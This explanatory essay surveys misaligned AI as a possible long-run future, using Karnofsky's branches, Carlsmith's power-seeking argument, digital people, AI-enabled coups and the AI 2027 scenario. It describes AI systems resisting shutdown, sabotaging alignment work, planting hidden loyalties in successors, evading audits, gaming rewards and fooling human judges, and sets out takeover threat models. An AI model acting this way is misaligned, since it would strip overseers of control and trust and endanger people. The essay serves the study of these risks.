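# Misaligned AI as a Long-Run Outcome: How It Could Shape the Future and How It Compares with Other Futures

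## What does it mean to call misaligned AI a long-run outcome?

Misaligned AI is artificial intelligence whose aims or behaviour differ from what its makers intended because of how its objectives turned out. Much writing on the subject deals with particular faults, such as a chatbot that flatters its users or a coding agent that games its tests. Some philosophers and forecasters ask more broadly what would happen if nobody solved the problem before AI systems became more capable than people. In that case, misaligned AI might determine the course of events, possibly for a very long time.

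Calling misaligned AI a long-run outcome means treating it as one possible answer to the question of who or what will run the world after AI has transformed it. Other possible answers are digital people, meaning minds like ours that run as software, and humans who keep control of the AI systems that work for them. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, framed the question in roughly this way in *The Most Important Century* (2021), a series of blog posts arguing that this century may matter more than any other.

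### The basic terms

Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* also compares its impact to that of the Agricultural Revolution and the emergence of humans. The definition is based on effects, so a system could qualify without thinking like a person or matching people at everything. Karnofsky's main example is a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA, which means one or more AI systems that can do everything people now do to advance science and technology.

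Misaligned behaviour is the competent pursuit of the wrong goal, which makes it narrower than malfunction. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) gives the example of a system built to make money on the stock market. If it loses money because it misjudged a share price, the result is unintended, but the system is not misaligned, because it was trying to do the right thing and did it badly. Carlsmith compares this kind of failure to an employee giving a poor presentation, and misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company. He admits that he has no rigorous way to separate flawed objectives from other faults and relies on the intuitive distinction.

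Most misalignment would not threaten the long-run future. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that runs an electrical grid for two towns but, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of them during certain storms. People could suffer badly, but the damage would be limited. But if the same system hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted engineers who tried to disconnect it from the grid, it would be power-seeking. Power-seeking means gaining or keeping control over resources, people or events, usually as a means to some other aim.

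An AI takeover means that AI systems, no longer under human control, decide what happens in the world instead of humans. Karnofsky sketches one way this could happen. Suppose training rewards a system for advancing technology or making money, and success at either often brings control over more electric power. The system might come to seek electric power for its own sake. Its behaviour would look much the same as before, so its makers might not notice the change until the system was very capable. If it could then outwit or outnumber the people who wanted to stop it, it would take over.

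Disempowerment means that nearly all humans lose the ability to influence the future, whether or not they survive. Writers on the subject often compare this to the position of chimpanzees, which still exist but whose fate now depends on human decisions. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but never ruled over them. Humans can also shape the AI systems they build, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans turned out.

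An existential catastrophe is an event that drastically and permanently reduces the value of the futures open to humanity or its successors. Human extinction is the clearest example, and a permanent worldwide tyranny would be another. Carlsmith takes the idea from the philosopher Toby Ord, who counts any new moral agents that humans give rise to as part of "humanity". The gradual replacement of biological people by digital descendants would therefore not necessarily be an existential catastrophe.

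Carlsmith describes a problem with the definition and leaves it unresolved. If a future counts as "open" whenever someone could choose it, even a permanent tyranny leaves good futures open, because the tyrants could always reform. If the definition instead depends on the expected value of the future, merely learning that the universe is smaller than we thought would count as a catastrophe. Either way, applying the term requires a judgement about value that "takeover" and "disempowerment" do not.

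### Karnofsky's diagram

A diagram that recurs throughout Karnofsky's series leads from today's world to transformative AI, then splits into three branches: a world of digital people, a world run by misaligned AI, and a world run by something else. All three lead to a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation.

Every branch of the diagram ends in expansion through the galaxy, so the important differences arise earlier, in the middle of the diagram. Karnofsky writes in *The "most important century" blog post series*, a summary on his blog Cold Takes, that the final civilisation could be a utopia, a dystopia or anything in between. Whoever or whatever runs the world when the expansion begins would have the best chance to determine which. In the misaligned AI branch, humans, and perhaps anything humans care about, have no place in the future.

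Many readers will find the claim about the galaxy the hardest to accept. Karnofsky defends it as fairly modest if one leaves out the date. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he suggests that many people would find a galaxy-wide civilisation plausible given 100,000 years of further technology, and that it would be odd to rule it out so soon after the first computers and spacecraft. He concedes that it may prove impossible. This weakens the rest of the argument less than it seems to, since misaligned AI could take control of the Earth and keep it without ever leaving, though the future at stake would be smaller.

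### Why the distant future might arrive early

Karnofsky places all this in the present century rather than the remote future because of an argument about economic growth. *The Duplicator* begins with the standard picture, in which output depends on labour, capital (such as machines and energy) and productivity. People supply labour, but they also have ideas, which raise productivity. If higher output lets the population grow, more people will have ideas, and output will rise again.

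He illustrates this with a toy economy. Two units of food support two people. Each has an idea that doubles food production, so output rises to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 units, enough for eight people. Those eight people have eight ideas, but the easy ideas are gone, so each new one multiplies output by only 1.5. Output still rises to 8 × 1.5⁸, or about 205 units. Growth speeds up even though each idea is weaker, but only because the number of minds grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

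On this account, the loop ran for most of economic history. It broke a couple of centuries ago with the demographic transition, when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. More output then made people richer instead of increasing their number, and growth settled at a steady rate that has doubled the world economy every few decades.

AI that could do research would restore the feedback loop. More resources would make it possible to build more AI systems, which would produce more ideas, which would lead to more resources. Such systems could also copy themselves, run at different speeds and work on better versions of themselves, whereas adding human researchers requires raising and educating children. Karnofsky thinks an economy with this kind of loop could double every year or even every month until it ran short of energy or atoms. In the interview he says that technological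 progress that might have taken 100,000 years "could become 10 years, could become 1 year".

There are good reasons for caution here. The growth models predict infinite output within about a century, which is impossible, so they must stop being accurate at some point. Karnofsky also notes an open debate over whether the last 5,000 years of economic data show the acceleration he relies on. And the loop needs every step of research to run without people, because even one essential step that depends on humans would limit the whole process to their pace. Karnofsky gives this as the reason ordinary computers never set off an explosion.

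That limit still holds at the end of 2026, but it has loosened a good deal. The AI developer Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025, but that AI cannot yet design its own successor unaided. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

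That doubling is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers, but research also takes judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

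If the doubling is real, the effect on research labour must be far larger than twofold. A model's capability depends on the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculates that if computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve roughly 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. She widens this range to between two and three times to allow for uncertainty.

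Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, achieving a gain through labour alone requires multiplying labour by the square of that gain, which here means by four to nine. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra estimates that about ten times as much labour is needed, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff report informally.

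She argues that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation points to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) within a year. But it may not compound, because the same exhaustion of easy ideas that pushes her estimate up to ten could also absorb the gains from better AI, unless AI's contribution keeps growing. Karnofsky's loop began as a thought experiment, and METR can now try to measure it, but the measurements do not yet show that it will sustain itself.

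### Two senses of "most important century"

Karnofsky attaches two rough probabilities to the diagram in Cold Takes' *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, both of which assume that something like PASTA arrives this century.

- **At least 50%** that this is the most important century for humanity, because humans as we know them stop being the main force in world events. Digital people could bring this about by copying themselves and working far faster than anyone else could follow. AI systems expanding across the galaxy in pursuit of their own objectives could do it too.
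- **At least 25%** that this is the most important century for all intelligent life in the galaxy, because whatever becomes the main force creates stable civilisations with "locked in" values that last for billions of years.

Neither number is the probability of a future run by misaligned AI, because a world of digital people would fit both descriptions equally well. The numbers also don't measure how likely a bad outcome is, since a lasting utopia would count towards the 25%.

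These odds are also conditional on PASTA being developed. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about two thirds. Applying that figure to PASTA brings the minimum odds without the condition to about one in three and one in six. He does not derive either figure from a model. He set the second at half the first as a rough indication, and says he chose the phrase "most important century" largely as a wake-up call. But by giving two figures, he separated a change in who runs the world from the permanence of that change, and he thought the change could well happen without being permanent.

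### Control, survival and the value of the future

Whether AI systems take control, whether people die, and whether the long-run future is bad are three separate questions. Almost any combination of answers is possible, but discussions of AI risk often conflate the questions.

AI systems could take control without killing many people. Carlsmith points out that a power-seeking system might rely heavily on peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services. Developers might also train out any tendency to harm humans directly but leave subtler forms of power-seeking in place. Vast numbers of people could also die without an AI takeover. Karnofsky expects that AI-driven science could produce devastating bioweapons or robot armies, which humans could use against one another.

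A long-run future can be bad without misaligned AI, takeover or mass death. For example, some digital people might use their control of virtual environments to hold absolute power over others indefinitely.

The most disputed case is a takeover that turns out well. In Carlsmith's six-step argument for existential risk, the fifth step holds that AI systems permanently disempower nearly all humans, and the sixth holds that this would be an existential catastrophe. Someone could accept the fifth step and reject the sixth. They might think that all sufficiently intelligent minds converge on similar and admirable aims, or that the AI systems in charge might be conscious and happy, or might care about some of the things humans care about.

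Carlsmith doubts that minds would converge on good aims simply because those aims are right. He says a program built to lose at chess would not discover, as it became smarter, that it ought to win or to relieve poverty. He finds other routes to optimism harder to assess. He also does not assume that humans should hold power over AI forever. He thinks sharing power with AI systems may turn out to be right, provided that humans choose it knowingly and do not have it forced on them by systems they failed to control.

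People can settle these questions by definition, without arguing for an answer. In *Implications of The Most Important Century*, Karnofsky describes the threat of misaligned AI as AI systems taking all power from humans, followed by a future that contains little people value. This description combines a loss of control with a loss of value, and it does not require that anyone die. A reader who adopts it has already accepted that losing control means losing most of what makes the future worthwhile, which Carlsmith thinks needs a separate argument.

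## What are the other branches, and can they overlap?

Judging how bad or how likely a future run by misaligned AI would be requires comparing it with other futures. Karnofsky's diagram names only one alternative, a world of digital people, and puts everything else in a box marked "something else". That box includes the future many people expect, in which humans go on directing their AI systems. Treating human control as a separate branch therefore refines his diagram. The "something else" box would still include, for example, a world where humans knowingly hand authority to AI systems that work as intended.

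### Digital people

In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a computer simulation of a particular person in a virtual environment. The simulated person would react to virtual hunger, weather or an inbox just as the original would. The most direct way to make one would be mind uploading, or simulating an existing human brain. But the term "digital people" also covers minds quite unlike ours, provided they count as descendants of humanity. For most of the essay, Karnofsky assumes that digital people are conscious, have human rights and can do most jobs. In a companion piece, Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, he calls the technology hypothetical but realistic.

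Copying would have the largest economic effect. A digital person with a hard problem could make hundreds of copies, have each try a different approach, then keep the most successful one and copy it many times. Copying on this scale would restart the growth loop that broke with the demographic transition. Karnofsky thinks the lack of a human body would matter little, because digital people could do everything needed to produce more computers, which would mean more digital people.

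They could also run faster or slower than biological humans. Karnofsky mentions speed-ups of thousands or even millions of times. At a thousand times human speed, a year of thinking would take just under nine hours. Running slowly would cost less, so a temporary copy could finish a task and then retire at a slow speed to a pleasant virtual life. Someone curious about meditation could have a copy practise it for several years, see the results the same week, and then decide whether to take it up.

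Whoever controls a virtual environment controls what the digital people in it experience. A decent controller could remove hunger, disease and pain, and make violence impossible by blocking the signals that make up a punch or a gunshot. But if the law let anyone who owns a server run whatever they liked on it, including copies of other people, owners could force the copies to work, experiment on them, or publish them for strangers to abuse. Karnofsky therefore treats basic rights for digital people as the minimum for an acceptable start.

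Digital people could live anywhere computers can run, so they could settle space much more easily than biological humans could. Computers need raw materials, energy and room, and the galaxy has plenty of all three. Karnofsky expects that the population could become "staggeringly large".

Much of this picture comes from *The Age of Em* (2016) by the economist Robin Hanson, who calls brain emulations "ems". Hanson assumes that emulation arrives before other kinds of AI can match human workers, and that nobody effectively restricts copying. He then uses ordinary economics to work out what follows. In his scenario, employers can copy an excellent worker for the price of some hardware, so competition drives wages down to roughly what it costs to keep an em running. Most ems are copies of fewer than a thousand original people. The economy doubles every month or so. Biological humans can no longer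 compete for jobs, and those who have investments live off them.

Karnofsky finds Hanson's book overly specific in many places and doesn't expect a real world of digital people to resemble it much. They differ more about the rules than the technology: Karnofsky starts by assuming that digital people have rights, while Hanson asks what competition would do with little regulation. The low wages in Hanson's world depend on unrestricted copying, so a society that limited copying could avoid them.

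### How close is brain emulation?

A program can act like someone without being a digital person. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it matches a brain's outputs, and an emulation only if it also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. By this standard, chatbots that imitate real people are not early versions of digital people.

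To emulate a brain, researchers must record the activity of its living neurons, map the connections between them after death (the map is called a connectome), and build a model that fits both. Complete connectomes exist only for small animals, such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. Among mammals, the largest dense reconstruction covers a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses (the junctions between neurons). The largest human sample is about the same size, less than a millionth of a brain, and researchers fully proofread only 104 of its neurons.

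Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing a neuron fell from $16,500 in the original worm project to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish, partly because AI now does most of the tracing. Even at $100 each, reconstructing the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace. The raw images would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

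Recording brain activity is further behind than mapping brain structure. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once with single-neuron detail. The closest attempts recorded about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and half the neurons in *C. elegans*. Researchers can keep fixed tissue under a microscope for as long as they need, but they can't do this with a living brain. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect maps of large brains to become feasible long before matching recordings do. They hope to learn from small animals how to infer what a neuron does from its structure. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

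The fruit fly shows how much is possible with only a map of the nervous system. Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* presents the first finished map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, which has over 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware. The map includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, so a model of the brain can send signals to a virtual body. After the map's release in September 2026, enthusiasts posted videos of the virtual fly playing computer games.

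Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined how these demonstrations worked and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly in one demonstration could play only the music track on which its maker had trained it, and it barely used what it saw. A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength or delay, so modellers have to guess or fit the missing values.

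Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, made a more serious attempt in March 2026. Its model of 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses walks and grooms itself in a physics engine. But Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the model cannot form memories because it has no rules for changing its connections in response to experience.

Lifelike behaviour is also weak evidence that a model works like the original brain. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring of a worm to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one, although worms have no legs. Similarly, a digital copy of a person could convince that person's friends and still not be an emulation of that person.

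Work on human brains uses much coarser data. In November 2026, Stanford University announced a project to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). These scans do not show individual neurons, so the model would be a simulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' sense.

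At this pace, human brain emulation is very unlikely to arrive before transformative AI, which counts against Hanson's starting assumption. This fits better with Karnofsky's view that AI will do the research that makes digital people possible. In that case, whoever controls the AI, whether humans or the AI itself, would decide whether digital people exist and on what terms.

### Futures that humans control

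In a human-controlled future, the number of people who direct the AI systems could range from nearly everyone to a single person.

*AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his team, describes in detail a future in which control is widely shared. As Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox summarise it, the United States and China agree to ban runaway improvement of AI by AI, with verification. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade in which people solve alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep their decisions reversible. The economy still roughly doubles every year.

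Such a deal is hard to reach when a small lead may be worth so much. In Cold Takes' *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, Karnofsky writes that if AI speeds up research as sharply as he expects, a country with a lead of months could end up with technology centuries ahead of its rivals'. He suggests that evenly matched powers could agree beforehand to share territory and resources no matter who wins, but he doesn't know whether anyone could enforce the agreement.

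Control can also be too widely shared. Karnofsky cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that better tools for home biology might let anyone with basic training kill millions. A world of shared control would therefore have to restrict most people's access to some capabilities, and someone would have to enforce those restrictions.

At the other extreme, a small group could use obedient AI to seize power. Even a dictator today depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who might refuse orders or go on strike. AI that could do their jobs would end that dependence. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three features of advanced AI that would make coups easier, even in established democracies.

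- **Open loyalty to a leader.** This does not have to begin with a plot. A head of state who is also commander-in-chief has a respectable reason to want military robots to follow his orders. During a war scare, the army might put them into service before anyone had settled what they should do if an order was illegal.
- **Secret loyalty.** A chief executive who had replaced most of the staff with obedient AI could tell it to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems. Each generation could pass the loyalty on, until an army bought systems that passed every security test and later took part in a coup. In 2025, deception of this kind was still basic and easy to discover.
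- **Exclusive access.** Rising costs and government centralisation could reduce the number of leading AI projects. Within each project, automation could reduce the number of people who use the best systems. Forethought calculates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of a system if each copy were as efficient as a human brain. A few executives might have all of them to themselves.

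These features reinforce each other, since a chief executive with exclusive access to the best systems could hide a loyalty in them that outside auditors lacked the tools to find. Forethought describes four ways to carry out a coup with military AI. The plotters could exploit a command structure that favours one person, activate a secret loyalty, hack the systems, or quickly build a new force in secret. Only the secret build-up could work before the armed forces had deployed autonomous weapons. Plotters would not need the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way.

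All this requires AI far beyond what existed when the report came out, and the report has to argue from how such coups could work because there are no cases to study. It also argues that countermeasures could make the risk very low. It recommends audits for secret loyalties, military AI from several suppliers, and a rule that no single person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup. The report accepts that a powerful leader could remove such safeguards on the way to seizing power, but replies that leaders may not even consider a coup unless they see a clear opportunity.

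### Other ways to divide the future

Other writers have sorted futures by something other than who runs the world, and some of their schemes capture things that Karnofsky's leaves out.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom sorts the ways humanity might lose its potential into four classes: it goes extinct early, stops developing for good, reaches technological maturity in a badly flawed form, or reaches it in good shape and is ruined afterwards. Unlike Karnofsky's diagram, this list separates early failures from late ones, but it leaves out futures that go well and does not distinguish futures by who is responsible. A takeover by misaligned AI could count as extinction or as a flawed future, depending on whether people survived, and a permanent human dictatorship could also count as a flawed future.

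In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes twelve scenarios and compares them by whether superintelligence exists, whether humans exist, and whether those humans are in control, safe and happy. His scenarios separate the possible outcomes of AI rule more finely. In "zookeeper", for example, an all-powerful AI keeps some humans like animals in a zoo, while in "conquerors" it gets rid of them. He divides human control more coarsely. The single scenario "enslaved god", in which humans confine a superintelligent AI and use it to produce technology and wealth, for good or ill, covers both a responsible public authority and the coup leaders in Forethought's report.

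In *Five Worlds of AI* (2023), the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak sort futures by how far AI progresses and whether people like the result. In the first, "AI-Fizzle", progress runs out before AI changes very much. Otherwise, civilisation either continues in a recognisable form, for better ("Futurama") or worse ("AI-Dystopia"), or changes beyond recognition, again for better ("Singularia") or worse ("Paperclipalypse"). AI-Fizzle is a useful addition because Karnofsky's diagram assumes that AI will be transformative. However, the scheme has no obvious place for a human tyrant with superintelligence. That world would be too unfamiliar to count as AI-Dystopia, and in Paperclipalypse the AI destroys humanity in pursuit of its own goals.

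Some schemes classify futures by what people do rather than by their outcomes. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, has published *AI Pathways*, two scenarios that differ in the kinds of AI people choose to build. This approach is useful to people who want to steer AI, but less useful for understanding what happens if nobody can.

Sorting futures by who rules them helps the study of misaligned AI because it separates failures to control AI from misuse of AI that humans control well. The two problems call for different remedies, and better alignment techniques could even make a coup easier by giving its leader more dependable AI helpers. But we can't tell whether life in a branch is good just from knowing who rules it.

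### One decision, two branches

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional account of the next few years that splits at a single decision. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. One system, Agent-4, develops its own aims, which are roughly to continue its research, gain influence and avoid shutdown. When OpenBrain asks it to design a successor that obeys the company, Agent-4 secretly plans to make the successor obey Agent-4 instead.

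The company's safety team notices that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to sabotage that work. Tools for reading its internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. None of this is proof, and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to carry on.

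In one ending, the committee carries on. The government spreads the AI through the military and the civil service, lets it direct a rapid build-up of robots, and loses control to it. The AI kills everyone and then colonises space.

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Engineers cut off the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 have been using to coordinate. Investigators then ask isolated copies the same questions, and the copies contradict each other because they can no longer agree on a story. The company goes back to systems whose reasoning people can read, and eventually builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee. If two members had voted the other way, misaligned AI would have ruled the world.

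Even the better ending leaves a small committee with power over humanity's fate, and it turns out fairly well because the committee uses that power mostly for good. The authors do not recommend this path, and they say the hopeful ending was harder to write because they had to steer the story towards a good outcome. Two endings written this way cannot show how likely either branch is, or that a real decision would divide the future so neatly.

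*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (Veld, 2026) gives OpenBrain two American competitors that are only a month behind, and explores what might happen if Agent-4 resisted shutdown. Under these assumptions, a slowdown depends on more than the committee's vote.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has also revised its dates several times. When it published the scenario, 2027 was the single most likely year in its members' forecasts for AI that could match humans generally, but their medians ranged from 2028 to 2035. Their forecasts moved later during 2025, as a chart by the forecasting company FutureSearch shows, and then moved earlier again. In April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough at writing software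 that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it.

The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) found that events were moving about 70–90% as fast as the scenario had predicted. It also revised the group's model to make very fast jumps in capability less likely. This affects the branch point as well as the dates, since slower progress would give a real committee more time to gather evidence before it voted.

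### Do the branches exclude one another?

The digital people and misaligned AI branches can overlap, partly because digital people may inhabit a world without ruling it. Karnofsky's wording hints at this distinction, since he writes of a world *of* digital people but a world *run by* misaligned AI. A human dictator who owned all the servers could rule billions of digital people. A misaligned AI could also create them to study human behaviour or use human skills, and that future would still belong to the misaligned AI branch. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the term "mind crime" for the danger that an AI might run simulations detailed enough to be conscious, and then mistreat or delete them.

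The boundary between digital people and AI systems is also unclear. Karnofsky counts some very unfamiliar minds as digital people because they descend from humanity, and someone might make the same case for an AI that learned from human writing. Deciding whether such an AI is humanity's descendant or has wrongly taken humanity's place requires a moral judgement about what humanity should want to leave behind.

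Humans and a misaligned AI can also share power at the same time. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, China's superintelligence is misaligned but weaker than the American one. The United States gives it some resources in deep space in return for its cooperation, while humans control the Earth. In the diagram, this outcome fits only under "something else."

One branch can turn into another over time. Coup leaders might rely on AI that only pretends to obey them, and Forethought expects such a coup could succeed until the AI systems seized power themselves. A reader who commented on the report on the forum LessWrong, under the title *AI-enabled coups*, argued that if AI systems win a coup and hand power to the person who ordered it, that is evidence that alignment works. But the reader also argued that the attempt itself would make an AI takeover much easier, because the plotters would have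 to trust AI with the use of force and could hardly ask other humans to keep it in check.

Humans could lose control of a democracy without a coup. Karnofsky asks in Cold Takes what would happen to voting if someone could copy a digital person or an AI system billions of times and every copy had a vote. The copies could also be designed to support a particular party. Biological humans would keep their votes but soon be a tiny minority, and power would pass to the copies or to whoever made them. A country could prevent this by restricting copying or the copies' right to vote, but it would have to act before the copies outnumbered everyone else.

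A world run by humans or digital people could probably shift to one run by misaligned AI more easily than the reverse. Humans or digital people would go on building new AI systems and could lose control of any of them, while misaligned AI that had taken over would have good reason to prevent a shift back. Karnofsky similarly notes that the other problems on his list seem irrelevant if misaligned AI defeats humanity.

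Because the branches can overlap, their probabilities need not add up to 100% unless the forecaster specifies a date and defines what counts as running the world. For example, a coup in 2035 that leads to an AI takeover in 2040 would count as human control in a forecast for 2036 and as misaligned AI in a forecast for 2050.

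## Why might AI systems seek power or disregard people?

Misaligned AI could come to run the world even if nobody built a system for that purpose. The usual argument is that developers reward a system for results during training, and it ends up with aims they did not intend. Greater intelligence would not correct those aims. Most ambitious aims are easier to achieve with more power, so the system would try to gain power, at people's expense if necessary. Critics accept parts of this argument, but they mainly dispute that a system will pursue power because power would be useful to it.

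### From training to aims

In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* (Cold Takes), Karnofsky describes most modern AI training as trial and error. A system attempts a task, at first more or less at random, and receives feedback on how well it did. Training then adjusts the system to make successful behaviour more likely. After enough attempts, the system does the task well, but its developers mostly cannot see how.

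Karnofsky uses "aim" to mean a state of the world that a system's choices and plans are geared to reaching. A system can have an aim without having feelings or consciousness. The chess computer Deep Blue worked out where each move might lead and picked moves that fitted a plan for checkmate. A shopping assistant told to find a great television at a great price could plan in the same way, but with many more moves available, such as sending emails, making phone calls or writing code. Deceiving a seller might also be a good move.

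AI systems can acquire the wrong aims through reward mis-specification, in which developers reward something other than what they want. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), describes a system that was supposed to win a boat-racing video game. Its developers rewarded it for scoring points, which seemed a reasonable measure of success, but instead of winning, it learned to steer in circles that let it collect points indefinitely.

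The same thing can happen when people do the scoring. Suppose a human judge rewards answers that seem right to her. An honest system and one that says whatever will seem right to her score equally well when her beliefs are correct, but the honest system scores worse when she is mistaken, so over time training favours the other one. Karnofsky considers adding a panel to check some of the answers, which makes the judging harder to fool but still rewards any answer that fools the panel.

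A system can also learn the wrong aim when the reward is exactly right. Training cannot cover every situation, so the learned aim may match the intended one during training but differ from it elsewhere. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Bales and colleagues give the example of a system trained to collect virtual apples and avoid attacks by monsters. It learned to collect shields, which helped with the monsters. In a new environment with no monsters, it wasted effort by continuing to collect shields.

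Even this case is ambiguous, because the system may have just failed to adapt. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) quotes a researcher who finds it hard to tell a wrong goal from a failure of ability. The researcher thinks a proper diagnosis would need better tools for understanding what happens inside AI systems.

Karnofsky compares training more capable systems to evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants, but it produced a species that pursues status, pleasure and power, and that invented birth control. This shows that a long process of selecting for one thing can produce intelligent minds that aim at other things. The analogy has limits, since developers can test a system and retrain it.

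### Would a more intelligent system have better aims?

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent values for its own sake. If this "orthogonality thesis" is right, even a very intelligent system might not see collecting useless shields as pointless.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent could excel at all of these yet care only about counting the grains of sand on a particular island. The thesis can hold even if moral truths exist. Even if anyone who fully understood those truths would be motivated to act on them, a superb planner might lack the faculty needed to understand them.

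The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that an AI could threaten humanity only if it had a richer kind of intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on its own goals. They think such a system would seek ethical coherence and might well abandon an arbitrary goal. Bales and colleagues reply that people have threatened large parts of humanity without examining their goals in this way.

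The thesis is about what is possible, so it cannot show that dangerous aims are likely. Developers' intentions, training data and the limits of the technology will all constrain the goals of real systems. As Bales and colleagues point out, the thesis could be true and still not matter if those goals turn out to be harmless.

### Power, indifference and incoherence

An AI system might value power for its own sake, like the one in Karnofsky's sketch that came to seek electric power. More often, writers imagine a system that wants power as a means to something else. A system that cared only about calculating the digits of pi would benefit from more computers and protection from anyone who might switch it off. Unlike a system that valued power itself, it would give up power whenever doing so produced more digits.

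An AI system can disregard people because its goal leaves out their welfare, even if it has no hostility towards them and no particular aim of ruling them. In an example quoted in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The system gives every living person tumours because that is the fastest way to run medical trials.

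An indifferent AI may also seek power, since none of its goals give it a reason not to take power from people. But an indifferent system with a small task that needs few resources might never do so. A system that cared a great deal about people might seek power to help them, whether or not they wanted its help.

AI systems can also do damage without consistently pursuing any goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of AI models' error is inconsistent in this way. They call a model a "hot mess" if it gives a different wrong answer each time, whereas a model that always gives the same wrong answer might be competently pursuing the wrong goal.

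They used a standard statistical formula, error = bias² + variance. Bias measures how far a model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. They define "error-incoherence" as the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always errs in the same way and 1 if its errors have no consistent direction.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, generally with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Longer attempts at the same question were also much less consistent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate, so the pattern doesn't seem to arise only because harder questions take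 more reasoning.

Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. Increasing the models' size improved their grasp of the right target faster than their ability to move steadily towards it. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal.

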